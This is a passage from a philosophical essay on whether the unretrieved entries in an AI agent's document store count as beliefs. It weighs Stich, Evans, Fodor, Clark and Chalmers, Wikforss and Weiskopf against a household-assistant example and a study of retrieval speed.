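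The Generality Constraint holds because a thought draws on separate abilities. Thinking that John is happy requires an ability to think about John and a grasp of what it is for someone to be happy, and neither is specific to that thought. Similarly, a speaker of the hundred-sentence language understands $Fa$ through one state for $F$ and another for $a$. But the speaker's tacit states only have to produce judgments about sentences, whereas the abilities required for thought are abilities to think about things, and the subject can use them in any of her thinking.

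The constraint differs from inferential integration, because a person can entertain a thought without believing it or drawing any conclusions from it. In Farkas's example, a person has a dentist's appointment and a lecture on the same afternoon but hasn't combined her beliefs about them. She can still think that the lecture is on Thursday or that the dentist has cancelled, so she may satisfy the constraint. Even if a brain injury permanently prevented her belief about the dentist from combining with anything else, she could still have the concepts involved and recombine them in other thoughts.

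A state can also be well integrated without satisfying the constraint. A machine might have several thousand lamps, each standing for a whole sentence. Lamp 17 stands for "the soup is poisoned", lamp 40 for "the guests are in danger", and other lamps for conditionals. If lamp 17 and the lamp for "if the soup is poisoned, the guests are in danger" are both on, the wiring turns on lamp 40. With enough conditionals, almost any lamp can help to turn on almost any other. The machine also prints any sentence whose lamp is on when someone asks about it.

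Lamp 17 therefore has the wide inferential connections that Stich describes, and the machine can report what the lamp stands for. However, the machine might have lamps for "the soup is poisoned" and "the tea is cold" but none for "the tea is poisoned". Nothing in it stands for poison or for soup separately, so it fails the Generality Constraint, and on Evans's view it has no thought about poison.

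Stich defines integration by the number of possible inferential routes between beliefs. The machine can be well integrated in this sense, because conditionals can provide as many routes as one likes. One might object that integration requires inferences like the one Stich's linguist makes in giving up a generalisation because of a counterexample. To make that inference, one has to see that both are about the same property. The machine could only imitate this if its builder had wired in a conditional for every possible counterexample. If integration does require such inferences, a well-integrated state will probably come close to satisfying the Generality Constraint.

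Stich describes a difference between two groups of psychological states. The difference can be a matter of degree, so he could treat a belief with very few connections as an odd borderline case. Evans, by contrast, describes what it is to have a belief at all. If he is right, neither a person nor the rat could have a belief that was useful for only one thing. Evans's condition also covers action, whereas Stich's integration concerns inference from some beliefs to others. Evans's condition doesn't refer to consciousness, so one can apply it without settling whether the subject is conscious.

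Evans therefore provides the strict requirement that the argument about the household assistant needs, but it concerns what a state could be used for. He objects to counting the axioms as beliefs because they could not serve other projects. He doesn't require a belief to influence every project directly, so his requirement doesn't rule out stored documents that an agent must first retrieve.

### Wright's objections and Davies's revisions

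Wright suspects that Evans's argument against treating the axioms as beliefs is decisive. He criticizes the account of tacit knowledge that Evans offers instead, so the condition on belief could hold even if all of Wright's criticisms succeed.

His main objection is that the evidence about learning and loss gives no reason to prefer the compositional theory. One could keep the list theory and add a causal claim, for instance that a single neural state contributes to the speaker's competence with every sentence containing $a$. This would explain why she loses those ten sentences together, without any axiom about what $a$ refers to.

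It is also odd that the compositional theory has 21 axioms but Evans attributes only 20 states to the speaker. No state corresponds to the axiom about combining names with predicates. A speaker with the 20 dispositions already combines names with predicates correctly, so another disposition would add nothing. But without that axiom, one can't derive the meaning of any sentence. Wright concludes that the dispositions don't capture the content of the axioms.

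Wright also objects that Evans defines tacit knowledge of names partly in terms of tacit knowledge of predicates, and vice versa. Evans acknowledges this, and Wright grants that it reflects something true about understanding words, since understanding a name does involve being able to understand sentences containing it, as long as one understands the rest of the sentence. But he thinks a proper account of a disposition should specify, without circularity, what it is a disposition to do and when.

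Wright suggests an alternative based on homing pigeons. One could explain how pigeons find their way home by writing a program that computes a flight direction from what a pigeon can sense, then investigating how real pigeons carry out something like it. Nobody would suppose that the pigeon believes the program. A theory of meaning could explain human speech in a similar way, and its axioms wouldn't need to match a speaker's neural states one by one. Wright admits that this requires a better account of what it is for a system to embody information.

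Martin Davies kept closer to Evans's approach. Waights Hickman explains in *(Implicit) Knowledge, reasons, and semantic understanding* (2020) that Davies takes tacit knowledge to be the causal structure underlying the dispositions, and requires this structure to mirror the way the theory derives its theorems. Davies also considers a 20-axiom theory that builds the rule for combining words into each of its ten predicate axioms. Its axiom for $F$ is that a sentence combining $F$ with a name is true if and only if the object named is bald.

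Davies distinguishes the 20-axiom theory from the 21-axiom theory by how speakers would revise their axioms. Suppose speakers started combining a name with a predicate to deny that the named object had the property. Someone with the 21-axiom theory, which has a separate rule for combining words, could adapt to all 100 sentences by revising that rule, but someone with the 20-axiom theory would have to revise all ten predicate axioms.

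Davies introduced revision partly because patterns of loss can be misleading. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* describes his example of a speaker whose theory is a plain list, but who stores the meanings of the 100 sentences in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells. Two types of nutrient keep the cells working. When the supply fails, she loses groups of sentences, just as she would if she had forgotten a name or a predicate. She seems to have the compositional theory, but only because of how the nutrients reach the cells. Davies objects that the way they are supplied isn't sensitive to the information in the cells.

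The blog post argues that revision may not solve the problem, since a similar story could be invented in which plumbing produces the right pattern of revisions. It also questions whether tacit knowledge is any kind of knowledge, since it is unconnected to the subject's reasons or concepts. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davies himself sees large differences between tacit and ordinary knowledge. He holds that what people tacitly know is inaccessible to consciousness, involves concepts that they possess only tacitly, and is inferentially isolated from what they ordinarily know. These differences include both of Stich's marks and Evans's point about concepts.

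### Can speakers reason from what words mean?

In *Knowledge of Meaning*, Weiss (2004) distinguishes tacit knowledge from implicit knowledge, which is a genuine attitude to a proposition even if the person cannot put it into words. He defends the view that speakers have implicit knowledge of what words mean. Waights Hickman agrees. She accepts Evans's condition on belief, which some defenders of this view reject, and argues that knowledge of meaning satisfies it.

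She argues that a fact can guide someone as a reason only if that person knows it, and that facts about meaning guide speakers in this way. She imagines two bilingual friends, David and Natalia, sitting with Jane and Anne, who speak only English. David wants to buy Jane a surprise present. Speaking Spanish throughout would be rude and would make the others suspicious, so he suggests in English that he and Natalia go to the market to look for a "regalo". In choosing that word, he is guided by the fact that "regalo" means "gift", his belief that Jane doesn't know this, and his wish to keep the secret without causing offence. The example answers Wright's question about what desire could have to do with knowledge of meaning.

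David could presumably tell us what "regalo" means, so his case doesn't show that speakers reason from rules they can't state. Waights Hickman therefore also uses the sentence "John saw the man with binoculars". Speakers can recognise its two readings, and may add a pause to make sure the listener chooses the right one, although most couldn't state the rules that produce the readings. Evans might reply that a tacit mechanism supplies both readings, and that speakers reason only about the results. Waights Hickman thinks the deliberate pause shows a deeper sensitivity to meaning, but a speaker could simply have noticed that pausing there removes one of the readings. Her case is stronger for words than for the rules for combining them. She accepts that her examples can't show that all knowledge of meaning is accessible to reason, and that some of it may be merely tacit.

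She also accepts that this knowledge is useful only for speaking and understanding. A speaker can't use it to check a linguist's theory, as Stich's example about Chomsky shows. Waights Hickman replies that the belief in that example is really that Chomsky is mistaken if $r$ is a rule of one's language, and that knowing $r$ implicitly doesn't involve knowing that it is such a rule. She compares the speaker to a man who unconsciously believes that women are oversensitive, and whose analyst tells him that he believes this. He accepts that if he has the belief, the analyst is right, but he won't conclude that the analyst is right while the belief remains unconscious. The belief may still affect what he thinks of a particular woman's complaint.

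On Waights Hickman's view, a belief needn't combine with every other belief. Even explicit beliefs sometimes fail to combine because of a person's limited abilities. Someone may believe two mathematical propositions and be unable to see how they are connected, however much teaching she receives. The beliefs need to be able to combine with others in her own thinking, so it doesn't matter that her teacher could connect them.

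The content of a belief may also limit its uses. Waights Hickman uses Weiss's example of knowing how to force checkmate with two bishops. While this knowledge remains implicit, we should expect it to be used only in chess, because that is what it is for. Within chess, its effect on each move can still depend on the position and what the player is trying to do. The belief that a food is poisonous isn't specific to any one activity, so if a state with that content affected only what its owner ate, its content wouldn't explain why.

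## Whether retrieval activates a belief or produces a new one

Stich and Evans wrote about states that work constantly at one narrow task, such as the rules that help a speaker understand every sentence she hears. A stored entry is idle most of the time, but once it reaches the context window, the model can use it for almost anything. Retrieval may activate a belief the agent already had, or the agent may have had only a text and come to believe its contents on retrieving it.

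### Four states compared

Stich's two tests are access and inferential integration. If access requires only the ability to report something, note 1 (Maya is allergic to peanuts) passes, because the assistant will mention the allergy when the user asks about it. Integration is harder to judge because the result depends on whether one checks before or after retrieval. The table compares an unretrieved entry with two of Stich's subdoxastic states and with an ordinary memory, such as a woman's memory of her mother's maiden name while she is thinking about something else.

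| State | What it can combine with now | What it can combine with after recall or retrieval | What can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stored grammatical rule | Other states of the language system, in understanding speech and judging sentences | Nothing more, because the speaker can't recall it | Learning the language; few beliefs, if any |
| A binocular disparity signal | Other visual signals, leading to beliefs about apparent depth | Nothing more, because the viewer can't recall it | What reaches the eyes; probably no belief |
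| A memory not now recalled | Disputed: perhaps many beliefs, perhaps nothing | Almost any other belief | Almost any relevant belief, often automatically |
| An unretrieved entry | Nothing in the context window; the search software only compares its vector with the query's | Anything in the context window, and whatever the model learned in training | An edit, which the agent could make on almost any grounds |

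The grammatical rule and the disparity signal each have a few inferential connections and can't gain more. Stich places such states in separate, special-purpose systems, and thinks states in different systems probably have few connections even with each other. The entry doesn't fit Stich's description of a subdoxastic state, because it isn't reserved for any particular task and it goes from almost no connections before retrieval to nearly unlimited ones afterwards.

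An entry that an agent hasn't retrieved isn't a belief just because it could combine with the agent's beliefs after retrieval. A sentence in a library book also does nothing until someone reads it and can then combine with anything the reader believes, but people don't believe everything in the library. Anyone who counts the entry as a belief has to show that it already belongs to the agent in a way that the book doesn't belong to its future readers.

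Jerry Fodor introduced the idea of encapsulation for something quite different from the entry, though the term might seem to fit it. *Precis of The Modularity of Mind* (Fodor 1985), a summary of his 1983 book, gives the example of a blink. If an old friend jabs a finger close enough to your eye and fast enough, you will blink even if you are certain he would never poke you. The reflex has no access to your opinion of your friend. Vision is similar in some respects. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, the arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, even after you have measured them.

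Fodor thinks perception involves inference, as thought does, because the light reaching the eye carries too little information to settle what is there. But like a reflex, perception can't draw on everything the person believes. He calls a mechanism of this kind a module, and compares it to a special-purpose computer with its own database. It can use only that database and its current input, and it can't access some of the information available to the person's other cognitive processes.

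A perceptual module makes inferences but can draw on only part of what the person knows. The Müller-Lyer lines, for example, still look unequal after the person learns that they are equal. An entry makes no inferences and does nothing until it is retrieved, but the model can then combine it with anything else in the context window. Fodor's reasons for separating perception from thought therefore don't carry over directly to an argument that entries are not beliefs.

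### The maiden name and the pupils

Stich's contrast between two questions is more useful. A woman asked for her mother's maiden name recalls a belief she already had, whereas one of Hess's subjects, when asked about the girl's pupils, forms a new belief, perhaps with the help of the state that had already registered the pupils.

Stich relies on integration to explain the difference, but an entry is isolated before retrieval and integrated after it, so we can't tell from integration alone which question retrieval resembles. The woman can also answer with her eyes shut, whereas Hess's subject presumably has to look at the photographs again. And she accepted the name when she learned it, but he never had a view about the pupils. Note 1 is like the maiden name in both respects, because the assistant accepted the note when writing it and can answer from the store without asking Maya again.

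Many stores also contain documents that the agent has never read. Suppose the user adds a 300-page boiler manual. The software splits it into passages and indexes them, but the language model has never evaluated whether any of it is true. When the user asks about the pressure valve, the assistant retrieves the right passage and reads it for the first time. This is closer to the question about the pupils, because information already in the system leads to a view that the agent didn't have before. Wikforss distinguishes a disposition to believe something from a standing belief in it, and the manual seems to give the assistant only the disposition. So retrieving note 1 may activate a belief and retrieving the passage from the manual may produce one, even though the software does the same thing both times.

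How the agent treats an entry on retrieving it might settle the matter. Clark and Chalmers list automatic endorsement among the features that make Otto's case clear. Kenneth Aizawa tests this condition in a blog post, *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment*. He imagines Dotto, who always recalls people's names correctly but never trusts the names that come to mind. Aizawa thinks Dotto still has memories of the names. Weiskopf replies in the comments that Dotto remembers a name without believing that the person has it. On this view, a memory need only be an accessible trace, but a belief also requires the person to treat what they retrieve in the right way.

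On Weiskopf's view, an assistant that relies on its notes without checking them is a better candidate for believing them than one that checks each note as if a stranger had written it. But this doesn't show that the assistant believed a note before retrieving it. Chalmers explains in the same discussion that by "endorse" he and Clark meant, more or less, "occurrently believe". Answering either of Stich's questions can end in an occurrent belief, whether old or new, so automatic endorsement is compatible with both accounts of retrieval.

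Retrieval also copies note 1 into the context window. If the user then deleted the original from the store, the assistant could go on avoiding peanuts for the rest of the task. The copy may not be a new belief, even though it can outlast the original. Clark (2008), in *Supersizing the Mind*, distinguishes the content of a mental state from its vehicles, the physical things that carry it. He takes having a belief to be a property of the whole system, within which particular vehicles play a special role. If the assistant believes that Maya is allergic, the note and its copy may be two vehicles for one belief, so we can't tell how many beliefs there are by counting texts.

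### Otto's reasoning and Inga's

Wikforss argues that Otto's notebook doesn't work like memory by writing out what each person has to think. Inga wants to go to the museum, believes that it is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto's reasoning takes longer:

1. He wants to go to the museum.
2. He believes that he doesn't remember where it is.
3. He wants to find out.
4. He believes that he writes this kind of information in his notebook.
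5. He wants to look in the notebook.
6. After looking, he believes that the notebook gives the address as 53rd Street.
7. He believes that he believes everything in the notebook.
8. He concludes that he believes the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there.

Otto's notebook can affect his other beliefs and desires only through these further ones. Inga's belief about the museum combines directly with her desire to go there.

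Clark calls this kind of objection the "Otto 2-step" and replies that we could also describe an "Inga 2-step", in which Inga first believes only that her memory holds the address and then retrieves it. We don't describe her this way, because she normally uses her memory without beliefs about it. Clark supposes that Otto has become so used to his notebook that he consults it just as automatically.

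Wikforss answers that the Inga 2-step changes the example. If all Inga believed beforehand was that her memory held the address, she would have no standing belief about where the museum is, yet everyone in the dispute assumes that she has one. For Wikforss, recall is just that belief becoming occurrent. She adds that even if recall were a mental action, Inga would not need beliefs about what her memory contains or about whether she believes it. One can explain Inga's walk without the extra step, but an explanation of Otto's must include why he took out his notebook.

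The first part of this answer does little to show that Otto lacks a belief, since it only restates that Inga has one. The second part is stronger. An experienced Otto might skip most of the eight steps, such as noticing that he has forgotten the address or considering whether he trusts the notebook, but he still has to reach for it.

In his foreword to Clark's book, Chalmers suggests that whether we attribute to Otto a belief about where the museum is may depend on which of his actions we are explaining. The natural explanation of why Otto reached for his notebook is that he didn't know the address and believed the notebook contained it, but if we ask why he walked north, it is natural to say he believed the museum was there. Chalmers compares this to a Necker cube, a line drawing that one can see as facing either of two ways. Similarly, if someone pauses before saying that 7 times 8 is 56,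 we may explain the pause by saying she didn't know the answer and had to think. But if she gets every question right, we may say she knew the multiplication table.

Wikforss objects that by the time Otto walks north, he has read the address and has an ordinary belief about it, since otherwise he would keep looking in the notebook. This explains the walk without attributing the belief to him before he looked. It seems right for a single trip, but it does less to explain why Otto reliably reaches the museum on many days. Chalmers can explain that reliability by pointing to the address, which was in the notebook throughout.

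In his 2009 review of *Supersizing the Mind* in the London Review of Books, Fodor objected to the idea that Inga consults her memory. If she had to remember that she remembered the address before she could recall it, she would need another memory to tell her about that one, and so on. Otto does consult something, his notebook, so there is one more step between his wanting to go to the museum and his getting there. Clark pointed out in a letter replying to the review that people sometimes consult things in their heads, as when someone imagines a Venn diagram and reads the answer to a puzzle off it. This example shows that consultation can be part of thinking, but not that ordinary recall works that way.

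Document stores complicate Wikforss's comparison because searches commonly start in one of two ways. In one design, the model works out that it needs Tom's address, writes a query, and reads the result, much as Otto does. In the other, the software uses the user's request as the query and adds the best matches to the context window before the model starts. The model doesn't decide to look anything up, and finding a note doesn't depend on a prior memory that the note exists, so Fodor's regress doesn't arise.

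The second, automatic design removes most of Otto's steps, although the model still has to read the retrieved text and accept it. Wikforss says ordinary beliefs interact without further beliefs and desires in between. By that standard, the automatic design comes closer to memory, even if both designs use the same store and notes. But it would be strange if the assistant's belief about Maya depended on whether the model or another piece of software started the search. The extra steps show that Otto is doing something Inga isn't, but they are less useful for deciding what an agent believed before the search.

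### Whether memories are idle too

One objection to the integration argument is that human memories also do nothing until someone recalls them. If that is true, being inactive before retrieval doesn't stop an entry from being a belief.

Recall need not involve bringing something to mind, though. When Smithies opens the fridge while thinking about his day, his belief about the milk guides him without becoming conscious. The belief may have been active all along, or an unconscious process may have recalled it at the right moment. If a process must first select the memory, the memory is idle until then, much like an entry. The comparison fails if many memories influence what people do without being selected. The museum and milk examples can't settle this question about how human memory works.

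Wikforss can point out that Inga's related beliefs change automatically when she hears that the museum has moved, which suggests that unrecalled memories do interact with other states. Clark describes biological memory as fluid and automatically responsive and a notebook as passive, and he doesn't claim that notebooks update in this way. He claims that someone can rely on a passive record so thoroughly in reasoning and recall that it would be artificial not to count the record as part of the mind.

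The objection at least shows that a belief can be idle on a particular problem, as in Farkas's example of the dentist's appointment and the clashing lecture. We could therefore reasonably require that a belief tend to become active when it matters. In an agent with a document store, whether a stored document meets that requirement depends on the search used to retrieve it.

### Searching by resemblance

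The search brings entries from the store into the context window when they resemble the query, but an entry can be relevant without resembling it. Note 1 matters to the request for a satay recipe because satay usually contains peanuts and Maya is coming to dinner. Seeing the connection requires combining these facts, but the search only ranks each entry by comparing its vector with the query's.

Two assistants could have the same notes and search software, with language models that differ only in that one has learned that satay contains peanuts. If both send the query "satay recipe for Friday", note 1 gets the same score in both. The better-informed model's knowledge would show why the note matters, but it affects the search only if it changes the query. The embedding model may also have learned something about satay in training, but both assistants use the same embedding model.

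The search software therefore resembles Fodor's modules more than the entries do. It works quickly from its own index and the current query, and most of what the agent knows doesn't affect it. Knowing about the peanuts doesn't move note 1 up the ranking, just as knowing that the Müller-Lyer lines are equal doesn't make them look equal.

Encapsulation can also be partial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* notes that speech perception might be closed to a person's beliefs but open to vision. The McGurk effect, in which seeing a speaker's lips changes the sound people hear, suggests this openness to vision. The search is similarly open to whatever the query contains, so a model can bring some of its knowledge into the search by writing a better query. Before suggesting a recipe for guests, a well-designed assistant would probably always look up who is coming and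 then search for their allergies.

It is harder to search for a connection that one has no reason to suspect. Suppose another note says that Tom's former wife has opened a restaurant on the quay, and the user asks the assistant to book a table for Friday at Bellini's, which is that restaurant. The note doesn't mention Bellini's by name, and few assistants would routinely check whether a guest used to be married to the owner. The assistant could easily spot the problem if it saw the note next to the restaurant's address, but it would already have to suspect something of the kind to write a query that would find the note.

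In his 1983 book, Fodor used the word "isotropy" to mean that anything we know could turn out to be relevant when we decide what to believe. A fact about plants might bear on a question in astronomy if someone found the connection. He regards this as typical of scientific reasoning and thinks ordinary thought is similar. In the *Precis*, he says that the higher a cognitive process is, the more it brings together information from domains that seem dissimilar on the surface. A search that ranks entries by resemblance is likely to do worst when the relevant entry comes from a domain that seems dissimilar.

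Unretrieved entries may still pass Stich's test. People also miss connections between their beliefs, and Fodor calls the way thought finds such connections deeply mysterious. Stich counts the routes by which a belief could lead to others, whether or not anyone takes them. For almost any two notes in the assistant's store, some query or series of queries would bring both into the context window, where the model could reason from them together. The need for retrieval makes many inferences unlikely but not impossible. Anyone who wants to exclude entries for this reason has to say how often a belief must become active when it is relevant, and neither Stich nor Wikforss sets such a threshold.

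### A store that an agent can read at every step

Searching much more often might help if missed connections are the problem. Khan and Lipizzi (2026), in *Memory in the Loop*, argue that agents search rarely because their stores are slow. A search takes about 110 milliseconds when the store is on a remote server, but about 100 microseconds when it runs inside the agent's own program. They propose that a store this fast can become part of the agent's working memory, the information it keeps ready for the current task.

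They calculate how many searches an agent can afford in each reasoning step. Let $r$ be the time that a step takes without memory, $c$ the time for one search, including the conversion of the query into a vector, and $\beta$ the largest share of the total time that memory may take up. The maximum number of searches is

$$f_{\max}=\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\cdot\frac{r}{c}$$

If a step takes one second and memory may use a tenth of that, an agent with a remote store and a remote embedding model has time for only 0.36 searches per step. With both running locally, a search takes about 117 microseconds and the agent has time for roughly 953.

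Khan and Lipizzi read Clark and Chalmers's criteria of constancy and direct availability partly as requirements on speed, so a fast enough store is eligible to be working memory. But they say the store becomes working memory only if the agent's program makes the agent consult it and act on what it finds there. They classify Otto's notebook as extended long-term memory because turning to a page takes longer than a step of thought.

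To test whether retrieval speed affects what an agent does, Khan and Lipizzi gave two small models from the GPT-5 family 24 security alerts to deal with, half of which repeated earlier alerts in different words. Before the agent investigated an alert, code checked the store for an earlier investigation of the same incident. These checks could take up to 100 milliseconds per turn, and the agent went ahead without a check when there wasn't enough time left. With the local store, the agents never repeated an investigation. When each check was delayed by 110 milliseconds, none could finish within the limit, and the agents repeated an average of 7.2 investigations out of a possible 12.

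This is good evidence that a slow store can cause mistakes if the agent has to ration its searches, but weaker evidence that the agent needs to search at every step. Agents that instead received the store's contents once, at the start of each turn, averaged only 0.6 and 0.4 redundant investigations, not a statistically significant difference from the local store. They could still miss repeats that arose within a turn.

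Search by resemblance also suits this task unusually well, since an earlier alert matters only if it concerns the same incident. But comparing the full text of the alerts would have worked badly, because some alerts about different incidents shared a template and had similarity scores as high as 0.94, while reworded alerts about the same incident had a median score of 0.58. Khan and Lipizzi avoided this problem by having the code compare short lines that named only the computer and the type of alert. Maya's allergy has no equally obvious label to match with a recipe.

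The code that checks for repeats is an exception to the claim that an entry has to reach the model before it can do anything. If the code finds a matching entry, it blocks the investigation without the entry entering the context window. But the entry's only effect there is to prevent a repeat, whatever else the agent might want to do with the information. On Evans's view, that would make the entry more like the rat's aversion to bad food than a belief.

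Khan and Lipizzi also tested a less specialised use of memory. In a conversation about planning a trip, a user mentioned five requirements, such as being vegetarian, and asked the agent to list them after they had dropped out of the context window. Without memory tools, the agents recalled none of them. With a fast store, four models recalled between 3.6 and 4.8 of the five on average. The store had kept everything the agents saved, but the agents searched it only once per conversation, and each search returned at most eight entries. The agents had often saved the same requirement several times in different words, and these copies crowded other requirements out of the results.

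When the researchers added code that skipped near-duplicates on saving, the averages rose to between 4.8 and 5.0. Agents that had no store but repeated every requirement in each reply, as instructed, got all five every time. This kept the requirements in the context window, so no retrieval step had to select them. Khan and Lipizzi show that the method becomes more expensive as conversations get longer.

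Khan and Lipizzi expect that a store taking 100 milliseconds to answer would have produced the same scores, because the agents in the trip experiment searched only once. They don't claim that the store in that experiment was working memory. Their proposal is more convincing for a store that the agent's program consults at every step, but even then it mainly concerns information the agent is using. Most of a person's standing beliefs are outside working memory at any given time. Being able to fetch note 1 in 100 microseconds doesn't mean that the assistant is already using it, or settle whether the assistant believes its contents before fetching it.

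Faster access would still help the household assistant, because it would easily have time for the second search that would have found Maya's allergy. At 953 searches per step and five entries per search, it could fetch 4,765 of its 10,000 notes if no two searches returned the same one. But reading the notes would take the model far longer than fetching them, so it would still have to choose what to look for, and it could book Bellini's without ever searching for Tom's former wife.

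## Whether beliefs must be updated while they are stored

A faster search might have shown the household assistant notes 3 and 4 together, but note 3 would still have given Tom's address as 12 Elm Street. A person who hears that Tom has moved to Leeds normally stops believing that he lives at Elm Street, without having to look for the old belief first. So one might require that a stored belief can serve as a premise and that it changes when the subject learns something that bears on it.

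A state can serve as a premise without being updated by new information, and the reverse is also possible. A traveller can use last year's train timetable as a premise in planning any journey, but nothing she hears about this year's trains will change it. Software might rewrite a summary file every time one of the assistant's notes changed, even though the assistant never opened the file. The file would stay current but contribute to no conclusion. An entry might therefore pass Stich's test, on the grounds that retrieval makes it available as a premise, and still fail to be a belief because it never changes.

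### Waldo, Otto and Wanda

Weiskopf (2008), in *Patrolling the Mind's Boundaries*, argues that notebook entries fail for this reason. He accepts that Otto's notebook meets all four of Clark and Chalmers's criteria, but thinks their list leaves out a central part of what beliefs do. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A state is a belief only if it plays the functional role of belief.
2. A central part of that role is that beliefs normally change in concert. When a subject learns something relevant to what she already believes, her related beliefs change appropriately.
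3. Notebook entries do not normally change when the notebook's owner learns something relevant to them.
4. So notebook entries do not play the functional role of belief, and are not beliefs.

Clark and Chalmers rely on functionalism themselves, so they can hardly object to the first premise. Weiskopf calls the feature in the second premise informational integration. In his example, someone who believes that Sam and Max are married will usually believe that they share an address. If she hears that they have split up, she will probably also change her mind about where at least one of them lives. Weiskopf doesn't give a general account of which beliefs are relevant to which, or which changes are appropriate. That would take a detailed theory of human reasoning, so he uses only everyday cases where the answer is obvious.

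One of these concerns Waldo, whose memory sometimes fails him. He keeps some facts in his head and writes others in a notebook, including the fact that the museum is on 53rd Street. Later he hears that the museum has been replaced by a bypass, and remembers this without writing it down. Most people would now believe only that the museum *was* on 53rd Street. If Waldo had also kept in his head that the museum café makes a good latte, he would stop believing that too, or put it in the past tense. But if the sentence about the latte is in his notebook, it stays in the present tense until he finds the page and changes it.

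Otto is worse off, because both facts are in his notebook. Page 10 gives the museum's address, and page 20 records its demolition. Writing page 20 did not change page 10. Weiskopf adds that Otto would be irrational if both pages held beliefs, but the point that the entries are inert doesn't depend on that. Notes 3 and 4 have the same structure, with Tom in place of the museum.

Weiskopf considers Wanda, who has a portable electronic memory plugged into her brain. It uses the same format and basic processes as her biological memory. The link is always active, so new information that reaches her brain also updates the device. Weiskopf thinks the device's states would be far better candidates for beliefs than Otto's notebook entries, even though the device is outside her body. A store that returns notes in 100 microseconds is like Wanda's device in speed, but quick access to note 3 does not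 correct it when note 4 arrives.

### What the updating condition allows

Weiskopf's condition is more permissive than the Wanda example might suggest, because it doesn't require external beliefs to change by the same mechanism as internal ones. He contrasts it with Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa's argument that adding on paper is not the same cognitive process as adding in one's head, because the two use different mechanisms. Under Weiskopf's condition, a machine or another kind of creature might keep its beliefs in order differently from people, provided the right changes happen.

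Updates to beliefs needn't be fast or unconscious, since people sometimes sit down and work out what else they have to rethink. A diligent Waldo could do the same for his notebook, checking every page whenever he wrote something new, or regularly comparing the notebook with what he remembered. Weiskopf accepts that this would integrate the notebook with the rest of Waldo's beliefs, but doubts that anyone does it. An index would make related pages easier to find, but Waldo would have to keep the index up to date as well.

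Wikforss is stricter than Weiskopf, because she requires beliefs to interact directly. She objects that new information gets into Otto's notebook only through his beliefs about the notebook and his desire to update it. The diligent Waldo also relies on such beliefs and desires, so his notebook would fail her test however well he kept it. So would the notes of an assistant whose model decides to open note 3 and correct it. Weiskopf's version seems preferable, since a person who has to reason her way out of an old opinion surely believed it before she gave it up.

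Stubborn beliefs are another apparent problem, because people keep believing things despite good evidence against them. Weiskopf replies that his claim is about typical beliefs, and about information that the subject *herself* takes to be relevant, so a fanatic who thinks nothing could count against her view still believes it.

Under this qualification, Otto's notes could still count as beliefs. If he has forgotten page 10 when he writes page 20, he doesn't take the demolition to be relevant to anything on page 10, so perhaps leaving that page unchanged doesn't violate the condition. To rule this out, information has to count as relevant if the subject would see its relevance on considering the two things together. Otto would easily see it, as Weiskopf notes, since only serious inattention could make someone miss the conflict with the sentences side by side. But the condition then requires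 some process that brings related information together, which is hard to provide in a store of 10,000 notes.

Weiskopf therefore denies only that extended belief is common. His argument is about notebooks, address books and laptops as people actually use them, and he says he has no argument that beliefs must be inside the body.

### Predicting the effects of news

Weiskopf argues that changing together is part of what makes states beliefs, and not just typical of beliefs as being white is typical of swans. We attribute beliefs to people largely to predict them, he says, and many of these predictions are about how they will respond to news. If he tells you that he has dyed his hair purple, you will stop believing that it matches his eyes. If he tells you that he has moved to another state, you will stop assuming that his old phone number works, although the entry in your address book stays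 the same. If we stopped expecting such changes, we would lose much of our reason for attributing beliefs.

The household assistant example supports this argument to some extent. The assistant learned in June that Tom had moved to Leeds. Anyone who treated its notes as ordinary beliefs would have expected it to ask for his new street before posting the parcel. Only someone who knew how the search ranks the two notes could have predicted that the parcel would go to Elm Street.

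After the event, however, the natural explanation is that the assistant had Tom down as living at Elm Street, which sounds very much like an explanation in terms of belief. The notes are also a good guide to the assistant's behaviour on subjects where nothing has changed. If the user asks what Maya is allergic to, we can safely predict the answer from note 1. Weiskopf could say that note 1 still lacks the role of belief, because it wouldn't change if Maya's doctor decided that she had outgrown the allergy. A functionalist can reasonably say this, since functional roles include what would happen as well as what does. But it means that a note that never goes out of date fails to be a belief because it wouldn't be updated in circumstances that never arise.

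Weiskopf thinks desires are integrated with beliefs in a similar way. Someone who wants a milkshake normally stops wanting it once she believes she has one. If the desire is in her head but the record that she has satisfied it is in a notebook, the desire may persist. He finds it hard to imagine desires stored outside the body, partly because a desire involves a felt urge. An assistant's to-do list comes fairly close to one, and the same problem can arise. If one note is a request to buy Tom a birthday card and another records the purchase, the assistant may retrieve only the request and buy a second card.

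### Three ways to defend the notebook

Defenders of extended belief have offered a different account of informational integration, which gives a larger role to action and to the thinker's situation. Suppose Otto walks to 53rd Street, finds a bypass where the museum used to be, and crosses out the sentence on page 10. Acting on an entry exposes it to correction, so the entry belongs to a system that does adjust to the facts, although Otto has to walk there and look for the adjustment to happen. If the parcel comes back from Elm Street and the assistant then edits note 3, the assistant's store has changed in the same way.

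People do correct many of their own mistakes this way, but this doesn't quite answer Weiskopf. Otto already had the information on page 20, and Weiskopf objects that it made no difference to page 10. Otto corrects page 10 after walking to the site and finding a bypass, which gives him the same information again, whereas most people who had heard about the demolition wouldn't have set out.

The same defenders argue that even if people usually integrate new information rapidly, automatically and unconsciously, belief doesn't require them to do so. Weiskopf largely agrees about speed and consciousness, as the diligent Waldo shows, but he insists that the changes happen reliably by some means. A defender could go further and require only that the subject be *able* to revise a belief, whether or not she is inclined to, and some philosophers do treat this ability as what matters. Otto can cross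 out page 10 whenever he likes and the assistant can edit note 3, so both would meet this requirement. But a person can also revise a shopping list written by somebody else, so the ability to make changes does little to show that the list contains her beliefs.

The remaining defence concedes that commonsense beliefs are updated as Weiskopf describes, but holds that notebook entries are similar enough to group with them for all practical and scientific purposes. Whether they are similar enough depends on the purpose. Treating Otto's notebook and Inga's memory alike may help to explain how Otto gets around the city week after week, but it clearly doesn't help to explain what each of them does in the week after the museum closes. Anyone who maintains a document store also has good reason to keep the distinction, because she has to know whether old notes will be updated automatically when an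 address changes or whether somebody has to correct them.

### Whether people revise memories in storage

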